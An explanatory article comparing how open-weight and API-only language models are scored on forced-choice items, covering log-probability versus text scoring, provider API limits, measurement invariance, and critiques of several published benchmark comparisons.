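# How scoring and answer extraction differ between open-weight and API-only language models

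## What can be read from an open-weight model and from an API-only model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. Researchers give these models the kind of questionnaire that psychologists and pollsters give to people, on political opinions, moral values or personality, and then compare one developer's models with another's. Much of this work uses forced-choice items, which are questions where the respondent must pick one answer from a fixed set.

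Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma, run it, and inspect the probabilities it computes. An API-only model such as Claude runs on its provider's computers. Researchers send it text through an application programming interface (API) and get back what the provider chooses to return, which may be only text. This difference in access can easily lead a study to score the models differently, taking the open-weight model's answer from its probabilities and the API-only model's answer from the text it writes.

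Suppose a study puts this item to one model of each kind:

> Which matters more to you? (A) Telling the truth. (B) Sparing someone's feelings. Answer with A or B.

For the open-weight model, the researcher looks up the probabilities that the reply begins with "A" and with "B". "A" has 60% of the two letters' combined probability. The API-only model returns only text, so the researcher collects 100 replies, drops those that choose neither option, and finds A in 45% of the rest. A single model can produce both numbers, so the 15-percentage-point gap does not by itself show that the open-weight model favors honesty more.

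### From probabilities to a written reply

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score (a logit, written z) for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting outside the model that sharpens the distribution when T is below 1 and flattens it when T is above 1. In a step called sampling, the software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends.

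After training a model on raw text, developers train it again on instructions and suitable replies. This instruction tuning teaches the model to answer as an assistant would, sometimes with a polite opening or a disclaimer before any choice. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on what that reasoning happened to contain.

The table below gives invented figures for one instruction-tuned model, sampled at temperature 1, that answers without reasoning first. It shows the probability of each opening token and the average number of replies out of 100 that would reach each outcome.

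| First token of the reply | Probability | Outcome in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.30 | 30 choose A |
| "B" | 0.20 | 20 choose B |
| "I" | 0.25 | 20 choose B, 1 chooses A, 4 choose neither |
| "As" (as in "As an AI") | 0.08 | 8 choose neither |
| "Both" | 0.05 | 5 choose neither |
| "Telling" | 0.05 | 5 choose A |
| "Sparing" | 0.04 | 4 choose B |
| Any other token | 0.03 | 3 choose neither |

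### Four ways to score the same item

First-token scoring picks the option label with the highest probability of being the first token of the reply. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and "B" has 0.20, the answer is A. A study can instead report A's share of the two labels' combined probability, which is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 60%. Both methods ignore the other half of the probability, which is on tokens such as "I", "As" and "Both".

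Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these numbers, the log-probabilities: −1.20 for "A" and −1.61 for "B". Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Option-string scoring relies on this. It asks how probable the full text of each option is as a reply:

log P(option) = Σ log P(token | the prompt and the option's earlier tokens)

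If "Telling the truth" is three tokens long, "Sparing someone's feelings" is four, and each token after the first has probability 0.9, the total log-probabilities are −3.21 for telling the truth (A) and −3.53 for sparing feelings (B), so the model's answer is A. Every extra token lowers the total, so many researchers divide by the number of tokens. That gives −1.07 for A and −0.88 for B, which changes the answer to B.

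In text scoring, the model writes its reply and a parser (a rule or program) finds the chosen option in it. The last column of the table adds up to 36 replies for A, 44 for B and 20 that choose neither. Of the 80 replies that choose an option, 45% choose A. In the opening example, the API-only model scored this same 45% and the open-weight model scored 60%, so scoring a single model in different ways can produce the whole 15-point gap.

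Text scoring is also sensitive to temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of "A" over "B" as the first token rise from 3:2 to 9:4. As the temperature approaches zero, almost every reply begins with "A", and a study run that way would report that the model always puts the truth first. Text scoring also only estimates its 45% from a sample of replies, whereas first-token scoring gets its 60% from a single computation. With 80 usable replies, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 80), or about 5.6 percentage points.

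Finally, a researcher can ask any model that writes text for verbalised probabilities, meaning a written statement of how likely it is to pick each option, such as "A: 70%, B: 30%". Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that this is a poor substitute for access to the probabilities the model computes. A language model has no direct access to its own output distribution, so nothing guarantees that the figures it writes match those probabilities. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues which found that the two often diverge. The written figures are sampled like any other reply, so researchers have to check how they relate to the model's choices.

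### What the full distribution adds

Researchers prefer to score with probabilities where they can get them, partly because this requires no long generation or parser and every item yields a score. Katz notes that the developers of GPT-3 already picked answers by the likelihood of completions, and that the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, scores hundreds of benchmarks this way.

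Probabilities are also more informative scientifically than a single reply. Suppose a model has to rate a statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and its most probable rating is 4. The probabilities of the five ratings might be 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.05, or they might be 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20. A single reply of "4" looks the same in both cases, but the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, differs. It is about 1.1 bits for the peaked distribution and 2.3 bits for the nearly flat one, close to the maximum of 2.32 bits for five options.

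Katz uses a prompt that sets out the task and the scale and stops just before the number. Katz then measures the surprisal (negative log-probability) of each number on the scale and takes the one with the lowest surprisal as the model's answer. Across four kinds of task, including spotting causal statements and figurative language, the surprisal curves had clear low points near the expected ratings, and entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items. These results are encouraging for classification, where answers can be checked against an expected rating. Items about values have no such rating, and Katz leaves open how far a large difference in surprisal reflects a strong preference.

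A model can split its probability for one answer across several written forms, a problem Katz takes from work by Holtzman and colleagues. In the example, "A", "(A" and "a" all count as choosing honesty, but they begin with different tokens, so a researcher who looks up only the probability of "A" misses the rest. Katz recommends careful prompt design, with consistent formatting and tests of several response formats.

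In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something. The example tests whether a model gives more probability to "leaves", which is unlikely but possible, than to "water", which would not work, regardless of the model's top answer. With open weights, a researcher can look up the two probabilities and compare them. Making the comparison from sampled text is nearly impossible, since the model may never produce either word.

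Asking a model to choose between two versions is a different task from comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. One paper makes this point about grammar. Comparing the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence tests whether the model tends to produce correct sentences. Asking which of the two is grammatical tests whether it can answer questions about grammar, and previous work suggests that this favours larger and more heavily tuned models. API-only models are often both, so a study that questions them but reads probabilities from open-weight models may be biased in favour of the API-only group. This evidence comes from items with a correct answer. On items about values, there is no better score for a larger model to get, so the bias may not run in the same direction, but the same reason to expect some bias applies.

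### What providers return now

Some early closed models gave users more access to token probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as one that takes text in and gives text out through a hidden procedure. They know of none since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that gives users either the full distribution or the probability of a token they choose. Without the probabilities of chosen tokens, researchers cannot use option-string scoring in its plain form, because they cannot submit "Sparing someone's feelings" and get its probability.

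Some APIs instead return log-probabilities for a short list of tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token the model wrote, along with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The service sometimes returns fewer than requested. *Create a model response*, the reference page for the newer interface, also lists log-probabilities as an option. If "A" and "B" are both on the list, first-token scoring works much as it does with open weights. If "B" is missing, the researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. Whether more can be recovered is a separate problem.

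Access has narrowed again with reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* restricts log-probabilities and the temperature setting to requests with reasoning effort "none", which was the default for GPT-5.4 and makes the model answer without reasoning first. The older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject requests that include either one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the rule, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so they cannot return log-probabilities under any setting.

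The next table sets out the position in late November 2026. The rows on particular closed models are OpenAI's.

| Access | Probability of any string the researcher picks | Most likely tokens at each position | Written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on the researcher's own hardware | Yes | The whole vocabulary | Yes |
| Open weights through a hosting company | Depends on the host | Some hosts return log-probabilities | Yes |
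| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning effort "none" | No | Up to 20 | Yes |
| The same three models with reasoning on | No | None | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | Yes, always after reasoning |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, reasoning effort "none" | No | Up to 20 | Yes |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | No | None | Yes |
| Any service that returns text only, such as ChatGPT in a browser | No | None | Yes |

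Such a table goes out of date quickly. OpenAI has already followed these models with GPT-6.2, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and according to its reference page, the supported settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Other providers set their own rules, and Michaelov and colleagues describe output probabilities as available from some APIs but far from all. The documentation may also be incomplete. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that log-probabilities came back empty when the request enforced a fixed output format. This is only one person's experience, but a researcher who needs both a fixed format and log-probabilities should test the combination before planning a study around it.

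These rules affect the honesty item in two ways. To get log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, a researcher has to switch off its reasoning, which is set to medium effort by default. The scoring then matches that of the open-weight models, but the model answers in a condition that many of its users never see. With GPT-6 Astra, the researcher cannot set the temperature either. A study that runs its open-weight models at temperature zero and Astra at its default temperature therefore treats the models differently in temperature as well as scoring.

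Open weights do not remove the difficulty that reasoning creates. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability that it finally chooses A is an average over everything it might have written on the way:

P(A) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(A | reasoning)

When a model reasons before answering, the total probability of an answer is a sum over every possible piece of reasoning. Someone with the weights can compute the probability of any one piece of reasoning and the probability of the answer given that reasoning, but there are far too many possible pieces to compute the full sum. In practice, they can sample many complete replies and count how often each answer appears, as they would through an API. They can still read the probability of "A" straight after the question, but that is the probability of answering "A" without reasoning first.

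### How much does restricted access rule out?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models can show that some behaviour is possible, but that they support evaluations and comparisons "only in principle". Missing probabilities are one reason. Another is that a provider can change or withdraw the model behind a name. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The system that produces the text can also include hidden instructions, filters and web search, so a researcher cannot attribute a reply to the language model alone. Providers often do not disclose how they sample tokens, and the APIs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer fully deterministic generation.

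This seems right for research into why models behave as they do, but it is somewhat too strict for forced-choice questionnaires. A researcher may want to know what people get when they put a question to a product, and then the product's text is the proper thing to measure. The paper accepts this for research on the social effects of AI systems. The restriction on information also applies only to API-only models. An open-weight model can write replies too, and a researcher can send both sets through the same parser. Lack of access therefore prevents a comparison of probabilities, but it does not force researchers to compare one model's probabilities with another's text.

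### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people. Suppose a depression questionnaire asks whether the respondent has cried in the past week, and more women than men say yes. The women in the sample may be more depressed. Women may also cry more readily than men at the same level of depression, in which case the item makes them look more depressed than they are.

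To find out which, researchers compare women and men who are equally depressed, judging by their answers to the other items. If about the same share of each says yes, the original gap reflected a real difference in depression. If 60% of the women and 30% of the men say yes, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means the groups answer it differently even when matched on the trait.

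Measurement invariance is the property that the instrument as a whole should have. People with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to:

P(score | trait, group) = P(score | trait)

When this holds, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their score once you know their level of the trait. Otherwise, two groups can have different average scores even if they don't differ in the trait.

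For language models, the group is the model family, and the trait might be the weight a model gives to honesty. This assumes that some stable tendency lies behind the answers, which is a larger assumption for a language model than for a person. If we accept it, the invented model above violates the equation, because its score drops from 60% to 45% when only the scoring method changes and its tendency stays fixed. If a study scores all its open-weight models by first token and all its API-only models by text, the method and the group coincide, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone which of them produced a gap.

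A standard test for DIF may not detect an effect of the scoring method, because it matches models on their answers to the other items, which were scored the same way. If text scoring lowers the share of A answers on one item out of twenty, the test can identify that item. If it shifts all twenty by a similar amount, the matching cancels out the shift, no single item stands out, and the gap between the families looks like a real difference.

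## Which published comparisons score the two groups differently?

For several years, researchers have published comparisons that score open-weight and API-only models differently, and new ones were still appearing in October 2026. They usually do this because they have different access to the two groups. Which group benefits depends on the scoring rules, which vary from study to study.

### One letter or one word

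Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, tested 16 models on 874 five-option questions from the Polish medical licensing exam. The study's 2024 revision covers GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and open-weight models such as Llama 3.1.

Every model received the same question, with the options in the same shuffled order, and an instruction to answer with A, B, C, D or E. For the open-weight models, the researchers added a bias term that left the five letters as the only possible output, and took the most probable letter. They did not have the same control over the newer API-only models, so they added a standing instruction to respond only with single letters and marked any other reply wrong.

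They also set the temperature to zero and cut replies off after one token, or two for Claude. At temperature zero a model writes its most probable token, so the two procedures are closer than they look:

- open-weight answer = the most probable of the five letters
- API-only answer = the most probable token in the whole vocabulary

The two scoring rules give the same result whenever the most probable token is an answer letter. If that token is "The", as in "The answer is C", the API-only model gets no credit, even if C is correct and more probable than the other four letters. An open-weight model with the same probabilities would get the point. Given the same probabilities, the API-only score is therefore never higher than the open-weight score.

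GPT-4o still came first with 84.2%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus (79.3%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (75.7%) and the best open-weight model, Llama 3 70B (74.6%). Since the rule works against the API-only models, it cannot explain GPT-4o's lead of almost 10 points over Llama 3. Gemini's lead over Llama 3 is only 1.1 points, or about 10 questions, so a few badly formatted replies could have changed it noticeably, but the paper gives no count of them.

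The same study also shows how much a score can depend on the scoring method alone. For the open-weight models, Bean and colleagues calculated "expected accuracy", the average probability a model gives to the correct letter. A model that always gives the correct letter a 55% probability would score 100% by its top letter and 55% by expected accuracy. Llama 3 70B barely changed, from 74.6% by top letter to 73.6% by expected accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.3% to 63.7%, and dropped from second place to last among the four leading open-weight models.

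Expected accuracy is also the average score from sampling one letter according to the model's probabilities. A study that sampled from one group at temperature 1 and took the top letter from the other could therefore find a gap of more than 10 points between Llama 3.1 and an identical copy. Bean and colleagues avoided this by using temperature zero for every model. They could not calculate expected accuracy for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but two older API-only models still returned the probabilities of their top outputs. Switching to expected accuracy lowered GPT-3.5's score from 64.4% to 63.7% and that of Google's PaLM 2 from 62.9% to 53.9%.

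Mixed scoring also appears in research on contested questions. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. With each question they supplied two passages from the web, one arguing for yes and one for no, and told the model to use only the information in them. A passage's "win rate" is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agrees with it:

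win rate = contests where the answer matches the passage / all contests with opposing passages

The researchers ran each contest with the passages in both orders and required each passage to face at least five different opponents. For three open-weight models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM), they compared the log-probabilities of the next token, but they told GPT-4 and Claude Instant to write only "Yes" or "No".

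This study uses scoring both to select passages and to calculate win rates. The researchers first gave the passages to the model under test and kept those where its answer matched the side the passage argued for, so each model had its own set of questions and passages. LLaMA-2 Chat's set had 238 questions and 2,208 passages. A different scoring method could change which passages a model is tested on as well as which ones win.

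Mixed scoring probably does little harm to the study's main purpose. Wan and colleagues wanted to know which features make a passage win, and they found that relevance to the question mattered much more than style, such as whether a text cites scientific references. They looked for this pattern within each model, where the scoring method is constant. They also balanced the data so that a model's general lean towards "yes" would affect convincing and unconvincing passages equally. Mixed scoring would be a bigger problem if someone used the same win rates to argue that GPT-4 is easier to persuade than LLaMA-2.

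### Full answers against a tagged number

The scoring methods for the two groups differ more in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark of 1,500 new mathematics questions at master's or PhD level, each with three options. It uses option-string scoring, adjusted for length, for open-weight models. API-only models instead receive a prompt that numbers the options 0, 1 and 2 and asks for one of these numbers inside an answer tag, with no text outside it. A reply with no valid number, or in the wrong format, counts as wrong.

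Raimondi and colleagues explain that the public interfaces they used gave no access to token probabilities. They also defend probability scoring, arguing that it gives the same result every time and needs no parser. To show how a parser can fail, they describe a model that writes "The correct answer is (c)" and gets no credit because a rigid rule misses it. Their own rule for API-only models could miss correct answers in the same way.

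The table gives each model's accuracy overall and in three of the five subject areas.

| Model | Access | Overall | Optimisation | Vector calculus | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Open weights | 70.4% | 71.6% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | Open weights | 81.5% | 81.7% | 74.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Open weights | 82.0% | 82.6% | 68.8% | 72.3% |
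| Qwen3 30B Instruct | Open weights | 87.9% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct | Open weights | 89.4% | 88.4% | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | API only | 86.5% | 83.2% | 83.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | API only | 90.6% | 89.6% | 77.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API only | 90.9% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 99.0% |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that proprietary models still lead and that specialised open models are quickly catching up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Qwen3-Coder by 1.5 points, or about 22 questions. If the two scores came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points. A gap this size could easily arise by chance, even if both models were scored identically.

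The format rule may have lowered the API-only models' scores. The paper doesn't report how many replies were invalid, but each one counts as an error, so a model's rate of invalid replies can't exceed its error rate. Claude got 9.1% of all questions wrong but only 1.0% of the Python questions, so at most 1.0% of its Python replies were invalid. Claude therefore probably didn't break the format often, although a model may be more likely to show its working on a long calculation than on a Python question. Gemini could have given more invalid replies, since about 200 of its answers were marked wrong. If 44 of those had the right answer in the wrong format, counting them as correct would raise Gemini's score to match Qwen3-Coder's.

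The open-weight models may also have had a handicap, because it is unclear whether their prompt listed the answer options. The API-only prompt lists all three. For the open-weight models, Raimondi and colleagues say only that the prompt contains the question statement and that the options are then scored as continuations. They add that this method reduces the influence of option order. That would follow directly if the prompt left the options out, but they don't say that it did.

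One of their sample questions asks for a stationary point of f(x, y) = x² − 4xy + 4y² and offers (0, 0), (2, 2) and "no stationary points". The function equals (x − 2y)², so every point with x = 2y is stationary, including (2, 1) and (4, 2). A model given the options only has to check two points. Without them, the question has infinitely many correct answers, and the score depends on which of the three option strings the model rates as the most probable next text.

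The API-only models may also have had the advantage of reasoning before they answered, which option-string scoring does not allow. The paper does not describe their reasoning settings. It reports a temperature of zero for all three, but according to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5 rejects requests that set a temperature, so GPT-5 may have run on default settings and reasoned before it answered. If so, reasoning did not help it much in vector calculus, where it scored slightly below Qwen3 30B.

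The researchers also used the same eight models, or close versions of them, to screen the questions. They looked for questions that many models got wrong, checked them by hand, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The test questions are therefore not independent of the models being tested, though this probably matters less than the scoring because people made the final decision.

The strict format can only lower the API-only scores, while missing options and the lack of reasoning would lower the open-weight scores. Because none of these effects has been measured, the direction of the overall bias is unknown. The API-only models' lead in ability could be larger than the 1.5-point gap, or there may be no lead.

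### Probabilities read and probabilities written

Researchers can also ask an API-only model for numbers and treat them as its probabilities. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a benchmark of 92,125 questions to compare ordinary language models with "System-1 models", which return a probability for each option in a single step and write no text.

The main comparison covers 78,362 questions in 87 tasks, from spotting phishing emails to judging legal clauses. The two groups of language models went through different procedures:

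- Each of the 13 open-weight models received one question at a time, with a short label for each option. The researchers read the probability of each label at the point where the answer starts and rescaled these to add up to 1.
- Each of the seven API-only models received all the questions about an input together and wrote a probability for every option in a structured format. The researchers divided each number by the total, and an option that the model left out got zero.

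Chen and colleagues explain that they wanted a full probability distribution for every question and that these APIs return text. To measure accuracy, they took the option with the highest probability as the answer for both groups. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 81.1%. The best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 73.9%, and GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 71.2%.

The difference in method matters more for their other measure, the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves:

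Brier score = Σ (p − t)²

The sum runs over the options, and p is the model's probability for an option. Where the source provides the share of people who chose each option, t is that share. Otherwise, t is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On a question with two options, a model scores 1.62 if it puts 0.9 on the wrong one and almost 2 if it puts 0.999 on it.

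Gemma-4-31B put at least 0.999 on its chosen option for 87% of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.474, slightly worse than Luna's 0.461, although Gemma was more accurate. Gemma may be more overconfident, or Luna's underlying probabilities may be just as extreme and it writes more moderate numbers when asked. Chen and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models' written probabilities can be better calibrated (closer to how often the model is right) than their token probabilities. If so, the API-only models have an advantage on the Brier score that comes from how their probabilities are obtained.

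In a related study of contested questions, Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a single passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings had little correlation with the passage's win rate. A model's written judgement and its choice can measure different things, even when a study gives both the same name.

Probabilities read from open weights also depend heavily on whether they are read before or after the model reasons. Most of the open-weight models answered without reasoning. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning first, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%. This moved it from one point below Luna to more than four points above, although Luna answered without reasoning in both comparisons. Qwen's Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430 because its average confidence rose from 81% to 97%.

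Small changes in the prompt can also affect scores. In one test, Chen and colleagues used the reasoning-mode prompt but closed the reasoning before the model had written any. This lowered the score by 2.1 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 3.6 for Gemma-4-26B and 13.5 for DiffusionGemma, compared with the ordinary prompt for answering directly. They attribute the loss to the models' tendency to continue reasoning when the label was due.

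### One model behind two interfaces

All the comparisons so far involve different models, so the scoring method and the model change together. One pair in System1-Arena comes close to separating them. OpenAI's Decisions API, in public beta in October 2026, takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. It runs on GPT-6 Luna, which the researchers also tested through its ordinary text interface, and they describe the two as the same language model with a different interface.

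This makes the pair unusual even within the study. Four other System-1 models have a parent language model in the benchmark, but their developers trained them further, so their weights differ from the parent's. The next table compares the accuracy of the Decisions API and GPT-6 Luna.

| Domain | Tasks | Decisions API | GPT-6 Luna | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 10 | 69.8% | 72.4% | −2.6 |
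| Knowledge and reasoning | 12 | 74.5% | 75.3% | −0.8 |
| Subjective judgements | 4 | 38.3% | 69.0% | −30.7 |
| Professional domains | 9 | 69.1% | 71.3% | −2.2 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 73.2% | 75.2% | −2.0 |
| Structured data | 5 | 76.0% | 77.3% | −1.3 |
| Code | 8 | 66.0% | 66.4% | −0.4 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 48.3% | 49.2% | −0.9 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 70.6% | 71.9% | −1.3 |
| Batch processing | 3 | 72.2% | 73.1% | −0.9 |
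| Judging model outputs | 10 | 67.3% | 67.1% | +0.2 |
| Safety and moderation | 6 | 81.0% | 86.5% | −5.5 |
| Routing | 7 | 65.0% | 62.2% | +2.8 |
| All tasks | 87 | 68.6% | 71.2% | −2.6 |

More than half of the overall 2.6-point difference comes from the four subjective tasks. Every task has the same weight in the overall score, so these four contribute 4 × 30.7 / 87, or about 1.4 points. On the other 83 tasks, the two interfaces differ by an average of about 1.2 points.

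The subjective tasks also most resemble a values questionnaire. They include moral judgements, such as an online forum's verdicts on who behaved badly in a dispute, and opinion questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, the World Values Survey and the US General Social Survey. Others cover how people rated hateful comments or the safety of chatbot conversations, and which jokes and arguments they preferred. The reference answers come from people, so accuracy here means agreement with human judgements, and a high score does not show that the model holds those views.

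Chen and colleagues do not explain the 30.7-point drop, but refusals are an obvious possible cause. The researchers give no accuracy credit for refusals or for replies they cannot parse, and they do not retry either. They note that the Decisions API's refusals are deterministic, so resending a request produces the same refusal. A service that declined moral or political questions would lose points on every one of them.

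The published figures do not show whether this happened. The paper gives rates of unanswered questions only for its agent tasks, in which a model chooses the steps of a longer job. The Decisions API left 0.1% of the single-step questions in those tasks unanswered, the same as Luna. If refusals alone caused the drop on subjective tasks, and the API was otherwise as accurate as Luna, it must have left about 44% of the subjective questions unanswered. That is possible if it refused one or two kinds of task almost entirely. Offensive content alone is a less likely trigger, because the safety tasks contain a lot of it and the same calculation gives a refusal rate of only about 6% for them.

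The Decisions API had a better overall Brier score than Luna (0.424 against 0.461), despite its lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues treat an unanswered question as if the model had given every option the same probability. A refused yes-or-no question with a definite answer therefore scores 0.5, while a confident wrong answer scores close to 2. Under this rule, a model that refused often could lose a lot of accuracy and keep a respectable Brier score. A model that answered everything with well-judged probabilities could also have a good Brier score, so the scores are compatible with refusals but do not prove them.

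Other differences between the two runs could have contributed. The researchers called the Decisions API directly from OpenAI but reached Luna through GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. They also gave Luna written instructions to act as a classifier and report probabilities, while the Decisions API took the options as separate fields. They sampled Luna only once per request, so the study does not measure how much its answers would vary if repeated. Random variation is very unlikely, however, to produce a 30-point difference across 2,846 subjective questions.

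The pair therefore doesn't give a clean estimate of the gap between read and written probabilities, but it shows that scores for what is described as one model can differ by 30 points on questions about morals and opinions, and by about one point on most other tasks, depending on how the model is accessed. If the two columns had been labeled as different companies' models, the gap would have looked like a difference in how well the models understand human values.

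## Why do a model's log-probabilities and its written answers disagree?

Most studies that use probabilities read them at the first token of the reply, but an instruction-tuned model often starts its reply with something other than its answer. Suppose a survey item asks whether a country should admit (A) more immigrants, (B) fewer or (C) about as many as now. The table lists first tokens of one model's reply, with an invented probability for each and how every reply starting with that token continues.

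| First token | Probability | Rest of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.55 | Chooses A |
| "I" | 0.30 | Refuses, as in "I don't have personal opinions" |
| "A" | 0.02 | Chooses A |
| "B" | 0.09 | Chooses B |
| "C" | 0.04 | Chooses C |

The three letters have a combined probability of 0.15. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.15, a step called renormalising, gives 13% for A, 60% for B and 27% for C. In replies sampled at temperature 1, the model chooses A 57% of the time, B 9% and C 4%, and refuses 30% of the time. Its most likely answer is B, fewer immigrants, under first-token scoring but A, more immigrants, under text scoring. Dropping the refusals widens the gap, because A's share of the sampled replies rises to 81% (57 of 70).

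The share of written replies that choose A is a sum over every possible first token:

P(reply chooses A) = Σ P(first token) × P(reply chooses A | first token)

First-token scoring keeps the terms for the three letters and discards the rest, which here hold 85% of the probability. Renormalising treats the discarded replies as if they would divide among the options in the same proportions as the letters. In the example they don't, because every reply that starts with "Sure" leads to A.

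Forcing the model to write a letter, as Bean and colleagues did with their open-weight models, gives the same 13%, 60% and 27%.

### How much probability do the options hold?

Renormalising is still common on contested items. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), for example, rescales the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" on an agreement scale so that they sum to 1, and uses ten sampled replies for models that do not return log-probabilities. The rescaled figures alone do not show whether the five tokens together had 15% or 99% of the probability before rescaling.

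*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable models' scores are, therefore distinguishes raw from normalised first-token confidence. In the immigration example, the model's raw confidence in B is 9% and its normalised confidence is 60%.

The total probability on valid answers varies widely between models and prompts. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measures it on a task where the model picks a whole number from a range. With the range set at 30, the total was between 21% and almost 100% in the instruction-tuned conditions kept for the main analysis. It fell as low as 0.2% in the conditions the study set aside. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the start of its reply already written for it, the total was below 0.01% at every range, so renormalised shares would be based on only that fraction of the model's probability.

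Instruction tuning can also make the opening of a reply almost fixed. In tests on school mathematics problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Forcing the model to start with one of the less likely tokens hardly changed how often it solved the problem. In the version without instruction tuning, replacing the most likely token with the twentieth lowered the success rate from 70% to 55%. The tuned model's first-token probabilities therefore reflected phrasing much more than the quality of the answer that followed. The problems had no option letters, so the result applies only loosely to questionnaires.

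### The 2024 measurements

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods give different answers to opinion questions. They gave six open-weight models 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys. The models were three sizes of Llama2-Chat, two versions of Mistral-Instruct 7B, and Mixtral. The researchers asked each question ten times, changing the order of the options each time.

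First-token scoring took the most probable option letter as the model's answer. For text scoring, each model wrote its most probable reply, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies labelled it as one of the options or a refusal. On the opinion questions, the two methods disagreed in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-Chat 7B. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for the 70B model, and was generally lower for the Mistral models.

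One Llama reply shows how log-probabilities and written answers can disagree. The instruction asked for a single letter, but the model wrote "Sure!" and a clause about the information in the question before giving its choice. Wang and colleagues tried increasingly strict instructions, the last of which told the model to start its answer with a single letter. The stricter wording reduced disagreement in five of the six models but did not eliminate it.

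They also compared the methods on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Items where the methods disagree | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2-Chat 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
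| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first version of Mistral gave different answers on about one question in seven, yet its accuracy changed by less than a point. About as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and others changed from one wrong option to another. Similar averages can therefore hide a lot of disagreement on single items. That disagreement would affect a study of values that compares models item by item, even if its overall scores matched.

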